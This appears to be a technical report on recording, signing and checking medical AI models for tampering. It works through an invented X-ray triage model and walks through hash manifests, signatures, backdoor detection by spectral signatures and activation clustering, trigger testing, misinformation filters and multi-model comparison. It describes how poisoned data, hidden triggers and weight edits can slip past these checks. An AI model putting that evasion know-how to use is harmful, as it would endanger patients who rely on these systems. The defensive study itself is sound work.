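Version 3.2 of the invented triage model is the retrained version, and version 3.1 is its predecessor. The table gives an invented record for version 3.2, with shortened hashes, and the purpose of each entry.

| Item | Entry for version 3.2 | What nobody could establish later without it |
|---|---|---|
| Data snapshot | 41,200 films from five hospitals, frozen on 3 March; 6,300 come from a hospital that supplied none for 3.1; hash 7be1… | Which patients and hospitals the model learned from |
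| Exclusions | 1,912 films, with a reason for each | Whether a weakness, such as poor results on bedside films, began with a gap in the data |
| Labels and labellers | Label software 2.4, which read the written reports; two named radiologists checked 1,000 films | Whether the labelling method changed between versions |
| Preprocessing | Cropping and scaling code, hash c02a… | Whether the hospital's software prepares films in the same way |
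| Training code | Hash 5d18… | Which instructions produced the weights |
| Settings and random seeds | Learning rate, number of rounds and seeds for five runs; run 3 chosen | Whether chance could explain a new error |
| Software and hardware | Library versions and graphics card model | Why a repeat run gives different weights |
| Base model | Version 3.1's weights, hash e6b3… | Whether a fault came from an earlier model |
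| Weights | Hash 9c4e… | Whether the hospital is running the approved file |
| Decision threshold | 0.30, the same as in 3.1 | Whether alerts changed because of the weights or the threshold |
| Prompt | None, because the model reads only images | For a language model, whether new wording changed the answers |
| Test results | Hashes of the test films and the test report | What evidence the approver had |
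| Trainer and approver | Two named people, with dates | Who made the version and who accepted it |

The data snapshot has to be a frozen copy. If a developer keeps only the database query that selected the films, rerunning it a month later may return different films, because hospitals correct reports and add patients. Google Cloud notes that version control for datasets is less mature than for code, so a company with excellent code records may still have poor data records.

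The entry for seeds should cover every run, including the discarded ones. If the manufacturer trained five models and released the best, part of that model's advantage on the test films was probably luck, and a reader couldn't tell this from a record of the chosen run alone.

Thresholds and prompts are easy to overlook because staff can change them in seconds without retraining the model. In its guidance, the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of American health care organisations that advises the government on cybersecurity, treats prompts as settings under change control. It asks organisations to define who may edit a prompt and how they will review the edit, to include clinical review if clinicians will see the results, and to keep old prompts so that they can restore them.

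### Hashing and signing the files

To hash a dataset, a program hashes each film and each label, lists the hashes in a fixed order, and then hashes the list. The final hash identifies the whole dataset. If a later check fails, the list shows which films or labels changed. Relabelling one film in the snapshot for version 3.2 would change one line of the list and therefore the final hash.

Any change to a file changes its hash, whether or not the change matters. For example, if an archive rewrites a date in an image file's header, the hash changes even though the picture is the same. Developers can avoid these false alarms by hashing the pixels separately from the header.

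A finished model usually consists of several files. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends listing the hash of every file in one document, called a manifest, and signing it. The software can hash portions of very large files separately to save time. The manifest should cover the whole release, including the preprocessing code and the threshold. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works through the templates and settings around a model, which developers often leave unsigned. Signing the entire release and checking it whenever the model runs would have prevented the attack.

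The signature is necessary because an intruder who can replace the weights file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. Creating the signature requires a secret key, which the manufacturer's software uses to compute it from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that manifest. Anyone who steals the secret key can sign altered models too. Sigstore, a widely used set of signing tools, reduces this risk with short-lived certificates tied to the signer's identity. It also records each signing in a public log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains, so an organisation can look for signatures it did not make.

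The Coalition for Secure AI's guide recommends signing a model as early as possible and again at publication, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and publication. If that happened, a company that signed only at publication would sign the altered file.

### Linking the records and approving a release

A lineage record connects the hashes. For version 3.2, the entry for the training run lists the hashes of the data, labels, code and base model as inputs and the hash of the new weights as the output. The entry for the release lists those weights together with the preprocessing code, the threshold and the test report. An investigator can then work backwards from the file on a hospital's computer to the films used to train it. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, changing an old entry breaks the links that follow.

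In *Medical Foundation Models Are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), an earlier version of the weight-editing study, Han, Nebelung and colleagues proposed a history of this kind for medical language models. Every fine-tuning or update would add a permanent record, and the system would accept an update only after it had passed automated medical tests and a number of clinical users had checked it. They acknowledged that even comparing hashes would require a dedicated tracking system and would be a challenge for regulators.

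Manufacturers usually keep their versions in a model registry, a database that records each version's status, such as candidate, approved or retired. A release could move through the registry as follows.

1. The training system registers version 3.2 as a candidate and writes the hashes itself, so that nobody has to copy them by hand.
2. A tester runs the registered file and attaches a report that includes the file's hash.
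3. An approver who did not train the model reads the report and signs the hashes of the report and the manifest together.
4. The registry changes the status to approved, and the release software refuses any version without that status.

Signing the report and the manifest together prevents the company from testing one file and releasing another. If different people train and approve a model, a single stolen password or dishonest employee is not enough to release it. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a software security specification, cites a case in which a contractor for the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap inserted code that redirected funds to himself. A second reviewer could have caught the change. Changes to a model are harder to review because people can't read its weights, so the approver depends heavily on the test report.

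Software can enforce some of these rules. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) argue that pipelines should check signed claims about a language model's training and release before promoting the model.

### A swapped weights file

Suppose an intruder gains access to the manufacturer's download server and replaces the weights of version 3.2 with an altered file of the same name and size. The hospital's software downloads the release and checks the signature on the manifest, which is valid because the intruder did not change the manifest. The software then hashes the weights file and gets 51d0…, while the manifest lists 9c4e…. Because the hashes differ, the software does not load the file, and the hospital keeps using version 3.1.

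The intruder could try to avoid this by writing 51d0… into the manifest, but the manufacturer's signature would then no longer match. If the intruder signed the new manifest with a different key, the signature would be valid but from the wrong signer. The hospital therefore has to check who signed the manifest as well as whether the signature is valid. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite models include this step, in which users specify the IBM identity they expect.

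Some substitutions would still succeed:

- If the intruder altered the weights before the manufacturer signed them, every check would pass.
- If the hospital checked the file only when it downloaded it, a later change on the hospital's own computer would go unnoticed. OpenSSF, the Open Source Security Foundation, advises checking the signature each time the model is used.
- If the intruder replaced the whole release with an older, faulty one that the manufacturer had properly signed, the signature would be valid. The hospital's software would also have to compare the version with a current list of approved versions.

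### What the available standards prove

A signature shows whether a file has changed since it was signed, but a purchaser or regulator may also want evidence of how the manufacturer made it. The table compares four kinds of record.

| Kind of record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF model signing | The files are the ones a named party signed | How that party made them and whether they work |
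| SLSA build record | Which system built the files, from which inputs and with which instructions | Whether the inputs were sound and the producer honest |
| Bill of materials in SPDX or CycloneDX format | Which models, datasets and software the producer lists as components | Whether the list is true, unless other evidence supports it |
| Model passport for medical imaging | How the developers collected, labelled and processed the data and trained the model | How the model performs after release |

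OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*). The Coalition for Secure AI reports that NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, and counts this as the first major model collection to do so. The signatures still carry limited information. When OpenSSF (2025) introduced the signature format, it described training data sources, model version and hardware as details it hoped to add. Its January 2026 summary, *AI/ML Security Working Group* (OpenSSF, 2026), still listed version 1.0 among its main achievements.

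SLSA was designed for ordinary software, where a build turns source code into a program. Google (2023) suggested treating a training run as a build, with a dataset among its inputs. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), an SLSA record identifies the builder, the instructions, the parameters, the environment and the hashes of the components. The current version of SLSA, 1.2, adds requirements for protecting source code. SLSA's guarantees for a product do not automatically cover its components, so a well-documented medical product may still be based on a foundation model with no build record.

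When a component turns out to be faulty, such as a foundation model with a backdoor, a hospital with good bills of materials can quickly find every product that uses it. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that hospitals demand a bill of materials for their riskier AI systems, and that vendors update it with each significant release. It should name the foundation model and its version, summarise the fine-tuning data, and list software libraries, outside services and known failures. If a vendor refuses to describe proprietary data in detail, the Council leaves the hospital to decide how much of a summary is enough.

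SPDX and CycloneDX are formats for writing such lists so that software can read them. SPDX became an international standard in 2021, but that standard does not include its profiles for AI models and datasets, which were added in version 3.0 in 2024. CycloneDX has a machine-learning format that lists a model's components. Either format makes a list easier to search and compare, but not more accurate.

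The idea of a passport comes from medical imaging, where *FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Osuala and colleagues, 2021) proposed that one should accompany a model throughout its life. Kalokyri, Kalantzopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *AI Model Passport*, later built a tool to create these passports and used it to document models that outline the prostate and suspicious areas on MRI scans. The models came from a European project with data from more than 14,300 patients. The tool records which hospital supplied each case, how the data were anonymised, who outlined the images and how experienced they were, each processing step, and the training settings. It collects most technical details automatically, but developers write the intended use and known risks by hand.

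The passport is the most detailed example of such a record in health care, but it is still a research demonstration. Kalokyri and colleagues showed that the tool could document a model, but did not measure whether the documentation helped anyone find a fault. To save storage, the passport records only the final model, so it would omit the four discarded runs of version 3.2. The team calls the tool open source, although only project members can access it, according to a footnote.

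The tool also identifies files with MD5, an old hashing method. MD5 detects accidental changes well, but someone who prepares two files together can give them the same MD5 hash, submit the harmless one for approval and later substitute the other. A medical manufacturer should use a newer method, such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to create two files with the same hash.

Elsewhere in health care, the use of these records seems to be at an early stage. Digital Health Insights reported that the Coordinating Council was promoting AI bills of materials for medical devices, but this does not show that manufacturers supply them. A talk that OpenSSF (2026) scheduled for October 2026 described AI models in general as still outside the established systems for recording how software is made. It listed fragmented lineage, unverifiable training environments, unsigned models and histories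 that people could alter unnoticed.

### Why repeating the training may not reproduce the weights

Even with a complete record, an auditor who repeats a neural network's training with the same data, code and seed often gets a model whose hash doesn't match the original. Repeating the build and comparing hashes does work for most ordinary software. Debian, a large collection of free software, continuously tests its packages by building each one twice under deliberately varied conditions, and the two results are identical for more than 96% of packages.

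Training a model again from the same recipe can produce different weights because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can then give a slightly different total. Graphics cards split long sums among many small processors, and the order can vary between runs or between models of card. Training repeats such sums a vast number of times, and each small difference affects the next adjustment to the weights. A different hash therefore does not prove that the manufacturer lied about its data. The manufacturer should keep the weights file as well as the recipe, because the recipe may never produce that file again.

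Rounding can also affect a finished model when someone converts it to another format. People who run open language models on their own computers typically use a compressed copy that stores each weight in fewer bits. The copy has a different hash from the original, so the supplier's signature does not cover it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face and found that none fully recorded the software conditions under which the publisher made the copies.

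The copies are easier to check than that result suggests. The file format has no field for this information, but a checker can sometimes find the right conditions by trial and error. When Liu and Tsai tried to recreate the compressed files from four collections, they could not reproduce any of the files in the most common format from the published information alone. After they supplied two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. One software setting removed the differences between the systems they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

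An approximate comparison of a model's weights can miss tampering that an exact match would catch. Liu and Tsai found that tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could go undetected among harmless rounding differences, and that their statistical check missed a targeted edit. A hospital that uses a compressed medical model should therefore ask whoever compressed it to record the conversion as a separate step and sign the result.

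### Deleted patients and federated training

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, with exceptions that include certain kinds of research. If the manufacturer deletes one patient's films from the snapshot for version 3.2, the snapshot no longer matches its hash, and nobody can repeat the original training exactly. If each film also has its own hash, the remaining films can still be checked, and a dated note can explain the gap. Deleting the films does not remove any effect they had on the model's weights, so the record should also show which released versions used them.

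Contracts can create much larger gaps. A sample clause in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) requires a vendor to destroy all of a hospital's data when the contract ends, including backups and logs. This protects patients' privacy, but if the hospital had let the vendor train on its films, the vendor would lose part of the evidence of what went into a model that other hospitals still use. The hospital and vendor would need to agree in advance on what the vendor may keep, such as hashes, counts and descriptions of the excluded films.

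In federated training, the coordinator never has the patients' records, so it cannot take a snapshot of them. It can store the weights that each hospital sends in each round, and each hospital can freeze its own data and send the coordinator a hash. An investigator could later use the hash to confirm that a hospital had kept the same dataset, but not that the hospital had trained on that dataset or labelled it correctly. If a hospital leaves the project and deletes its records, nobody can check its hash against the data any more. Kalokyri and colleagues' passport tool does not yet support federated training.

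### Models reached through a supplier's interface

Many medical products that use language models send each request to a foundation model on the supplier's computers. The product's manufacturer never receives the model's weights, so it cannot hash them. Its record of the model consists of a name, a version label and whatever the supplier chooses to disclose. Suppliers may be unwilling to share more with a customer. This is one reason for the FDA's idea of a master file, which suppliers could give to the agency in confidence.

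The main protection is version pinning, in which the manufacturer requests a specific dated version instead of a general product name that the supplier may redirect to a newer model at any time. Pinning helps only while the supplier keeps the old version available and unchanged. The manufacturer has no file to compare, so it has to trust the label. The supplier might also change a safety filter or hidden instructions without changing the weights.

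The Coordinating Council's guide suggests contract terms for hospitals that buy AI products:

- The vendor gives 30 days' notice of ordinary updates and 72 hours' notice of security patches, with detailed release notes.
- The hospital tries each update in a test environment and may delay or refuse it.
- The vendor helps the hospital return to the previous version if an update makes the product worse.
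- The vendor gives at least 12 to 18 months' notice before it retires a product.

These are proposals, and a small hospital may not have the bargaining power to obtain them. They also depend on the device company's contract with the supplier of its foundation model. A device company that gets only 30 days' notice of a new model cannot test its product on that model and still give the hospital 30 days' notice. If the supplier withdraws the old model, the hospital can refuse the update only by switching the product off. The device company would therefore need longer notice from the supplier than it promises to its customers.

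Announced and unannounced updates can both change answers that matter to patients. A customer who moved from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 took on the increase in unsafe answers that Li and colleagues measured, but could see from the names that the model had changed. OpenAI's unannounced update to GPT-4o in April 2025 left the product's name the same. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* (Kishore and Navaneethan, 2026) describes the arrangements for monitoring silently updated models and deciding who is liable for them as immature.

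A manufacturer can partly make up for the missing hash by recording the model's behaviour. For every request, it can log the version it asked for, the version the supplier reported, its own prompt version and the time. It can also send the same test questions every day and keep the answers. Because the wording can vary even when the model hasn't changed, the manufacturer should compare rates of error or unsafe advice instead of checking for identical text.

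The set has to be large enough to detect a change. If a new model answered 4% of requests unsafely, a set of 50 requests would have about a one in eight chance of producing no unsafe answers. The manufacturer could use a change in the daily results to decide when to question the supplier, but only the supplier could establish whether the weights, the filters or the hidden instructions had changed.

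## Checking data and models for tampering

A model file can have a valid signature and still contain a backdoor or come from poisoned data. Manufacturers can look for such tampering when data arrive, before and after training, and while the model is in use. They need several checks because each one misses some attacks. For example, searching the training data cannot reveal edits made directly to the weights, like those Han and colleagues made.

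### Sources and access

A developer can consider who could have altered the training data before searching it. Alber and colleagues sorted the sources in The Pile by how easily a member of the public could have added misinformation. They rated PubMed's articles and abstracts as stable, and they rated general web crawls, GitHub, Stack Exchange and user-submitted subtitles as vulnerable. Most of the medical terms in The Pile came from PubMed, but web crawls also supplied a significant share. A developer could use such a list to decide which sources to leave out or check more closely.

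Some of the ratings are debatable. Wikipedia is rated stable because volunteers police it, but Alber and colleagues acknowledge that vandalism of less popular articles may go unnoticed. Peer review can also miss false information, as it did with a reference to bixonimania, an invented disease.

A hospital can limit who may add films or change labels, log every change by account, and keep new films apart until someone has checked them. These measures won't stop an insider whose job is to label films, but the log would show what that person changed. Abtahi and colleagues warn that building its own model does not inherently protect a hospital. Its insiders can still reach the data, and its team will probably rely on outside software and foundation models.

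### Duplicates, outliers and a second look at the labels

Hashes reveal exact copies of a film, and software that compares shrunken images can find near copies. If the same film appears twice with different labels, someone should find out why. For written records, Abtahi and colleagues suggest watching for a drop in the variety of language, which might expose scripted visits by fake patients. Doctors who paste standard phrases into their notes would also make the language less varied, so false alarms seem likely. Comparing records across patients also raises privacy questions. They read American and European law as permitting such comparisons for security, provided the hospital has a formal protocol and a documented reason.

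Searches for unusual data work better when run on each contributor's data separately. Abtahi and colleagues describe a case in which one of 50 hospitals contributes 20,000 examples, 250 of them poisoned. If every hospital contributes equally, the poisoned examples make up 0.025% of the combined data, a share they consider invisible to statistical searches. But they make up 1.25% of that one hospital's data, where a change in the share of positive labels might stand out.

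Looking for outliers among the raw pixels is unlikely to reveal poisoned images. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, using simple images of handwritten digits, 10% of them poisoned. Sorting the raw images into two groups classified only 58.6% of them correctly, compared with the 90% they would have got by labelling every image clean.

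Experts can also relabel a random sample without seeing the existing labels. Suppose someone has deliberately mislabelled 250 of the 41,200 films behind version 3.2 of the invented triage model. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about six of them, with a 99.8% chance of containing at least one. But if honest mistakes affect 2% of films, the sample would also contain about 20 of those, and six more would not look suspicious on their own. The investigator would have to notice that all six labels came from one account, or that they all marked a collapsed lung as normal.

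In a dataset of a million films, the same sample would have only a 22% chance of including any of the 250. Relabelling also fails when the poisoned images are correctly labelled. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences in *SoK*. They consider these attacks more realistic than mislabelling, but found that researchers rarely test defences against them.

### Spectral signatures

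Poisoned films that look ordinary to a person may stand out in the numbers that the trained model computes from them. Each layer of the model produces a list of numbers for each film, and the lists from later layers describe features that matter for the answer. A backdoor trigger strongly affects the answer, so training tends to amplify it. The films that contain the trigger then end up with similar lists, some distance from those of other films with the same label.

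Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used this to build a detector in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. For example, a model might describe each film with only two numbers. Of 100 films labelled normal, 96 are clean and lie around (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The other four contain a trigger and lie around (13, 0).

1. The software averages all 100 films, which gives a centre of (0.52, 0), and subtracts this from each film.
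2. It finds the direction in which the films vary most. Here that is the first number, because the four distant films stretch the group that way.
3. It measures how far each film lies from the centre along that direction and squares the result. A poisoned film at (13, 0) scores 12.48², or about 156. A clean film at (−2, 1) scores 2.52², or about 6.
4. The developer sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned films, here four. The software removes one and a half times that number, so it discards the six highest scorers, which are the four poisoned films and two clean ones.
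5. The developer trains a new model on the remaining films.

A real model uses hundreds or thousands of numbers per film, but the calculation is the same. The score is ((r − m) · v)², where r is the film's list of numbers, m is the average list for its label, and v is the direction of greatest variation. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results.

Tran and colleagues proved that the clean and poisoned groups separate if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group and ε is the poisoned share. With a standard deviation of 1, a 4% share needs a distance of about 12, and a 1% share needs about 24. A smaller amount of poison is therefore harder to find, although the method can work at shorter distances than the formula requires.

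Tests of the method used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, with poisoned images equal to 5% or 10% of one class. Before cleaning, the trigger made the models misclassify 74% to almost 100% of test images. After cleaning and retraining, that rate usually fell to within about one percentage point of a clean model's, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92% to 93%. In one run, the backdoor largely disappeared even though the method missed 57 of 250 poisoned images.

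The method always removes something, even from a clean dataset. In medicine, the highest-scoring films could show rare presentations of a disease, which a model needs to learn, so someone should look at them before deleting them. The method can also miss every poisoned image. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on an attack without the visible trigger and wrong labels that Tran and colleagues had used. The method picked out 135 of 800 images, and in most tests none of the 100 poisoned ones was among them.

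### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues use the same internal numbers, which they take from the model's last hidden layer, to divide the examples with each label into two groups. They first condense each example's numbers to about ten, then group the examples with a method called k-means. It picks two centres, assigns every example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

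K-means always produces two groups, so the developer has to work out whether either one contains poison. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to do this:

- **Size.** Poisoned examples tend to form a small group, while clean data often split more evenly. In their tests, the most uneven split of clean data was 70 to 30.
- **Separation.** The silhouette score measures how much closer examples lie to their own group than to the other. Clean classes scored 0.11 or less and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
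- **Retraining without the group.** A new model, trained without the suspect examples, classifies them. If it mostly gives them some other label, the original labels were probably wrong. This worked best, although it takes the most computing.

A person can then inspect the group. When Chen and colleagues tiled the suspect "speed limit" images into one picture, it clearly showed stop signs with a sticker on them. A radiologist could review a suspect group of films in the same way. Chen and colleagues could then repair a model by correcting the labels of the poisoned examples and continuing its training. For handwritten digits, this took 14 passes through the corrected examples, compared with 80 passes through all the data to train from scratch.

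The method found nearly all the poisoned examples in Chen and colleagues' tests on digits, road signs and film reviews, even when they merged several digits into one varied class. However, *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that subtle triggers can leave poisoned and clean examples poorly separated. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many sets of clean images had higher silhouette scores than sets that included backdoored images.

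Medical data could well cause such false alarms. Zech and colleagues' model could almost always tell which hospital an X-ray came from, so X-rays with the same label might split into groups by hospital, or by whether they were taken at the bedside or standing. A suspect group would then reveal a shortcut, which is worth knowing about but is not tampering.

### Combining the two methods on chest X-rays

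In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) tested both methods on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, a public dataset with 4,708 training X-rays labelled as pneumonia or normal. The backdoor made models classify pneumonia X-rays as normal when the image contained a small bright square. Tamang poisoned 1%, 5% or 10% of each training set, included an unpoisoned control, and trained five models for each setting.

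An image's combined score is the average of two numbers. One is the image's rank by spectral score among images with the same label, from 0 to 1. The other is 1 if clustering flags the image and 0 if not. To limit false alarms, clustering flags the smaller group only if it makes up no more than 35% of its class. In the table, the AUC is the chance that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one. The second column gives the poisoned share of the class that received the false labels. Most of these values follow from the class sizes.

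| Dataset and share poisoned | Poisoned share of the affected class | Trigger works | Spectral AUC | Poison found by clustering | Combined AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 4% | 98.9% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 16% | 99.9% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 28% | 100% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9% | 91.7% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 33% | 96.5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
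| CIFAR-10, 10% | 50% | 97.2% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

On the X-rays, the combination clearly beat spectral scores alone. Tamang does not claim that it beat clustering, because the study measured the two differently. They can be compared roughly, since the AUC of a yes-or-no flag is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. With 10% poisoned, clustering found 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays and flagged no clean ones, for an AUC of about 0.998. The combined score reached 0.996, so combining the methods seems to have added nothing there. A stricter rule, which required both methods to flag an image, did worse than clustering alone in the one run that Tamang describes in detail. It found 145 of 235 poisoned X-rays, while clustering found all 235. Neither flagged any clean X-rays.

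Both methods failed on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned, although the backdoor worked almost perfectly. At that rate, half of the affected class was poisoned, so the 35% limit probably stopped clustering from flagging anything. Tamang does not explain why the spectral method failed, but the worked example above suggests a reason. If half the films lay at 0 and half at 13, the centre would be at 6.5, and clean and poisoned films would get the same score. Tran and colleagues' proof also assumes that less than half of the class is poisoned. A developer who relied on either method would therefore also need to check for a class that had suddenly doubled in size.

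Clustering flagged no images in three of five runs on clean CIFAR-10 data, but it wrongly flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images in the other two. The runs differed only in their random seed, and Tamang could not explain the result. Clustering produced no false alarms on clean X-rays.

These results are encouraging, but they come from an easy version of the problem. The X-rays measured 28 by 28 pixels, the trigger was a plain square, and even the lowest rate was 40 times the 0.025% in Abtahi and colleagues' example. Easy tests are common in this field. Abad and colleagues found that researchers had tested more than 73% of the defences on CIFAR-10 or handwritten digits, and had almost never tested them against an attacker who knew about the defence. They also ran over 3,000 experiments, and the results varied substantially with the set-up.

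Both methods also need the training data and access to the model's internal numbers. A manufacturer that uses a foundation model through a supplier's interface has neither. In a federated project, each hospital would have to search its own films, and a dishonest one could skip the search. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), however, uses spectral scores in a defence for federated learning. Coordinators can also limit the influence of unusual updates when they combine the hospitals' weights, but Abtahi and colleagues warn that an attacker can keep a harmful update within the normal range.

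### Why ordinary tests miss triggers

A manufacturer that cannot examine the training data can still test the finished model, but the test films may not include the trigger. Suppose the trigger is a rare marking that occurs by chance in 1 of 10,000 films. A test set of 2,000 films would have about an 82% chance (0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of containing no film with the marking. The manufacturer would need roughly 30,000 films for a 95% chance of including at least one. Even then, one such film would add only one error, which nobody would notice in a model that already misses 8% to 12% of collapsed lungs. If the attacker adds the trigger only to chosen films after release, no ordinary test set will contain it.

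A perfect test result also does not prove that a model makes no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. After 2,000 cases without an error, the true rate could be as high as 0.15%, at the 95% confidence level. For a hospital that reads 10,000 films a month, that would be 15 errors a month. The rule also assumes that future films resemble the tested ones, but an attacker can make them differ.

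Testers can instead add possible triggers themselves. They could take 200 films on which the triage model correctly flags a collapsed lung, add a side marker, a border or a line of text to each, and count how many the model no longer flags. Repeating the test on the previous version would show whether the weakness is new. However, testers can try only the marks they think of, and for a language model the trigger could be any phrase. A mark that changes the result may also be a shortcut the model learned by accident rather than a planted trigger.

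### Screening a language model's answers

A filter on a model's answers can work without finding the cause of a fault. Alber and colleagues built one around a knowledge graph, a database of facts that each state how two medical concepts are related, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache". Their graph held 416,302 relationships among 21,706 concepts.

1. GPT-4 extracts the medical claims from an answer and writes each in the same three-part form.
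2. A small language model finds the closest matching concepts and relationship, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma".
3. The software checks whether the graph contains that combination. If not, it marks the claim as possible misinformation.
4. For a negative claim, the software reverses the result. "Aspirin does not treat haemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no entry saying that aspirin treats it.

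Hackaday's *Examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025) reports that the test used 1,000 random passages. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful passages (its recall, or sensitivity), and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful (its precision). Its F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), was 85.7%. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high, but it doesn't count the harmless passages that a filter correctly leaves unflagged.

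The filter classified 78.1% of passages correctly. Together with the other figures, this implies that about 71% of the test passages were harmful and that the filter wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. A second set of results in the same supplement, labelled "manual", implies a false alarm rate of about 22%. Harmful answers should be much rarer in a real product. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, the filter would catch about 92 of them and also flag between 2,200 and 5,600 harmless ones. Only 2% to 4% of its warnings would be correct, and clinicians would soon ignore them.

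The filter would miss some errors. It checks whether a claim is true in general, so it could approve a drug that is right for the disease but dangerous for this patient. It cannot detect that a summary has left out an allergy, and a graph of simple relationships is poorly suited to checking doses. It may also reject a true statement about a new treatment that is not yet in the graph. Such gaps can be large. When Alber and colleagues tried a well-known American medical vocabulary instead of this graph, they found no path in it from appendicitis to appendectomy.

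An attacker could also target the graph. Alber and colleagues used one that software had compiled from PubMed. *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models*, by Yang, Xu and colleagues, investigates whether an attacker could corrupt such graphs with machine-written papers.

Alber and colleagues tested three simpler remedies on poisoned models, and none significantly reduced harmful answers. They prompted one model to follow the best medical evidence, gave it relevant PubMed abstracts, and fine-tuned another on 16,407 medical questions and answers. The tested models had not learned to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better in a modern chatbot.

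### Comparing several models

Another approach is to run several models on the same patient and review the cases on which they disagree. *Leveraging Imperfection with MEDLEY A Multi-Model Approach Harnessing Bias in Medical AI* (Abtahi, Astaraki and Seoane, 2025) first proposed this as a way to show doctors a range of opinions. In its test, more than 30 language models assessed 12 invented cases, and agreement ranged from 48% for a form of dementia to 95% for sarcoidosis. This shows that the system can display disagreement, but not that it can detect poisoning.

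The 2026 paper by Abtahi and colleagues adapts MEDLEY to look for tampering. For an X-ray model, a hospital would run the current version alongside the previous two and models from other companies. It would first measure how often they normally disagree, then look for a sudden rise, especially in one group of patients. If one company's model disagrees with all the others, that model is suspected of having been tampered with. If all the current models agree but differ from older versions, medical practice has probably changed. The paper labels all of these arrangements "unvalidated" and lists cost, the number of alerts, false alarms and drift as open questions.

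The number of alerts could be a serious problem. Abtahi and colleagues say that expert radiologists disagree on about 3% to 5% of cases. If the models did the same, the invented hospital would have 300 to 500 disputed films a month, and eight additional missed collapsed lungs would not stand out from the normal monthly variation. They propose training staff to look for patterns instead of investigating each film. That might work if all eight came from one scanner, but it would do little to detect a backdoor that affects one film every few months.

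Agreement between models is reassuring only if their errors are independent. *OPERA* (2026), a paper on biomedical image analysis, assumes this when explaining why agreement suggests a reliable answer. If three independent models each miss 8% of collapsed lungs, all three will miss the same one in about 1 in 2,000 cases. If all three were trained on the same poisoned public dataset, they could miss the same patients every time. Abtahi and colleagues argue that models with different designs and data are unlikely to share a weakness. Different data probably matter more, because their review found that similar numbers of poisoned images worked against models with quite different designs.

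Past versions have the same limitation. Version 3.1 would help expose poisoned films that first entered the data for version 3.2, but if the films were already in the data for 3.1, the two versions would probably agree. Keeping old versions and competing products running also costs money, and a small hospital may not have staff to review the results.

### Simpler models

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that some clinical decisions may require models that people can understand and check. Their example is Dynasmile, a dental system that reduces a video of a smile to 13 points on the face and eight measurements. If a poisoned version put a point in an anatomically impossible place, a simple rule would catch it. They also cite a diabetes model with built-in clinical rules, which was up to 80.5% accurate, comparable to less transparent models.

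Such rules catch impossible answers, but an attacker can choose a false answer that is plausible. "No collapsed lung" is the right answer for 98% of the invented hospital's films, so no rule about plausible outputs would reject it. An interpretable model would help more if it also showed which part of the film led to its answer.

Simpler models may also be less accurate. Results from one diabetes model don't show how much accuracy an X-ray model would lose, and the evidence on other defences is only loosely related. Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, found that training a skin-image model to resist altered images cut its accuracy on ordinary ones by 12%, but that defence protects against changes to the input, not against backdoors. In the invented hospital, any loss of sensitivity would mean more missed collapsed lungs,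 even if nobody attacked the model. Choosing a simple model is much easier for tasks where it performs about as well as a complex one.

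## Comparing a new version with the old one

Records and tampering checks can show that a new version is the file its manufacturer meant to build, but not whether it finds more disease than the version it replaces. To find that out, the manufacturer has to run both versions on the same patients and settle several questions before it sees any results.

### Stating the change and setting limits

The manufacturer first writes down what the update should achieve. For version 3.2 of the invented triage model, the aim might be to raise sensitivity by five points at the hospital that supplied the 6,300 new films, without lowering it at the other four. Otherwise, the manufacturer could pick any measure that happened to rise and call the update a success.

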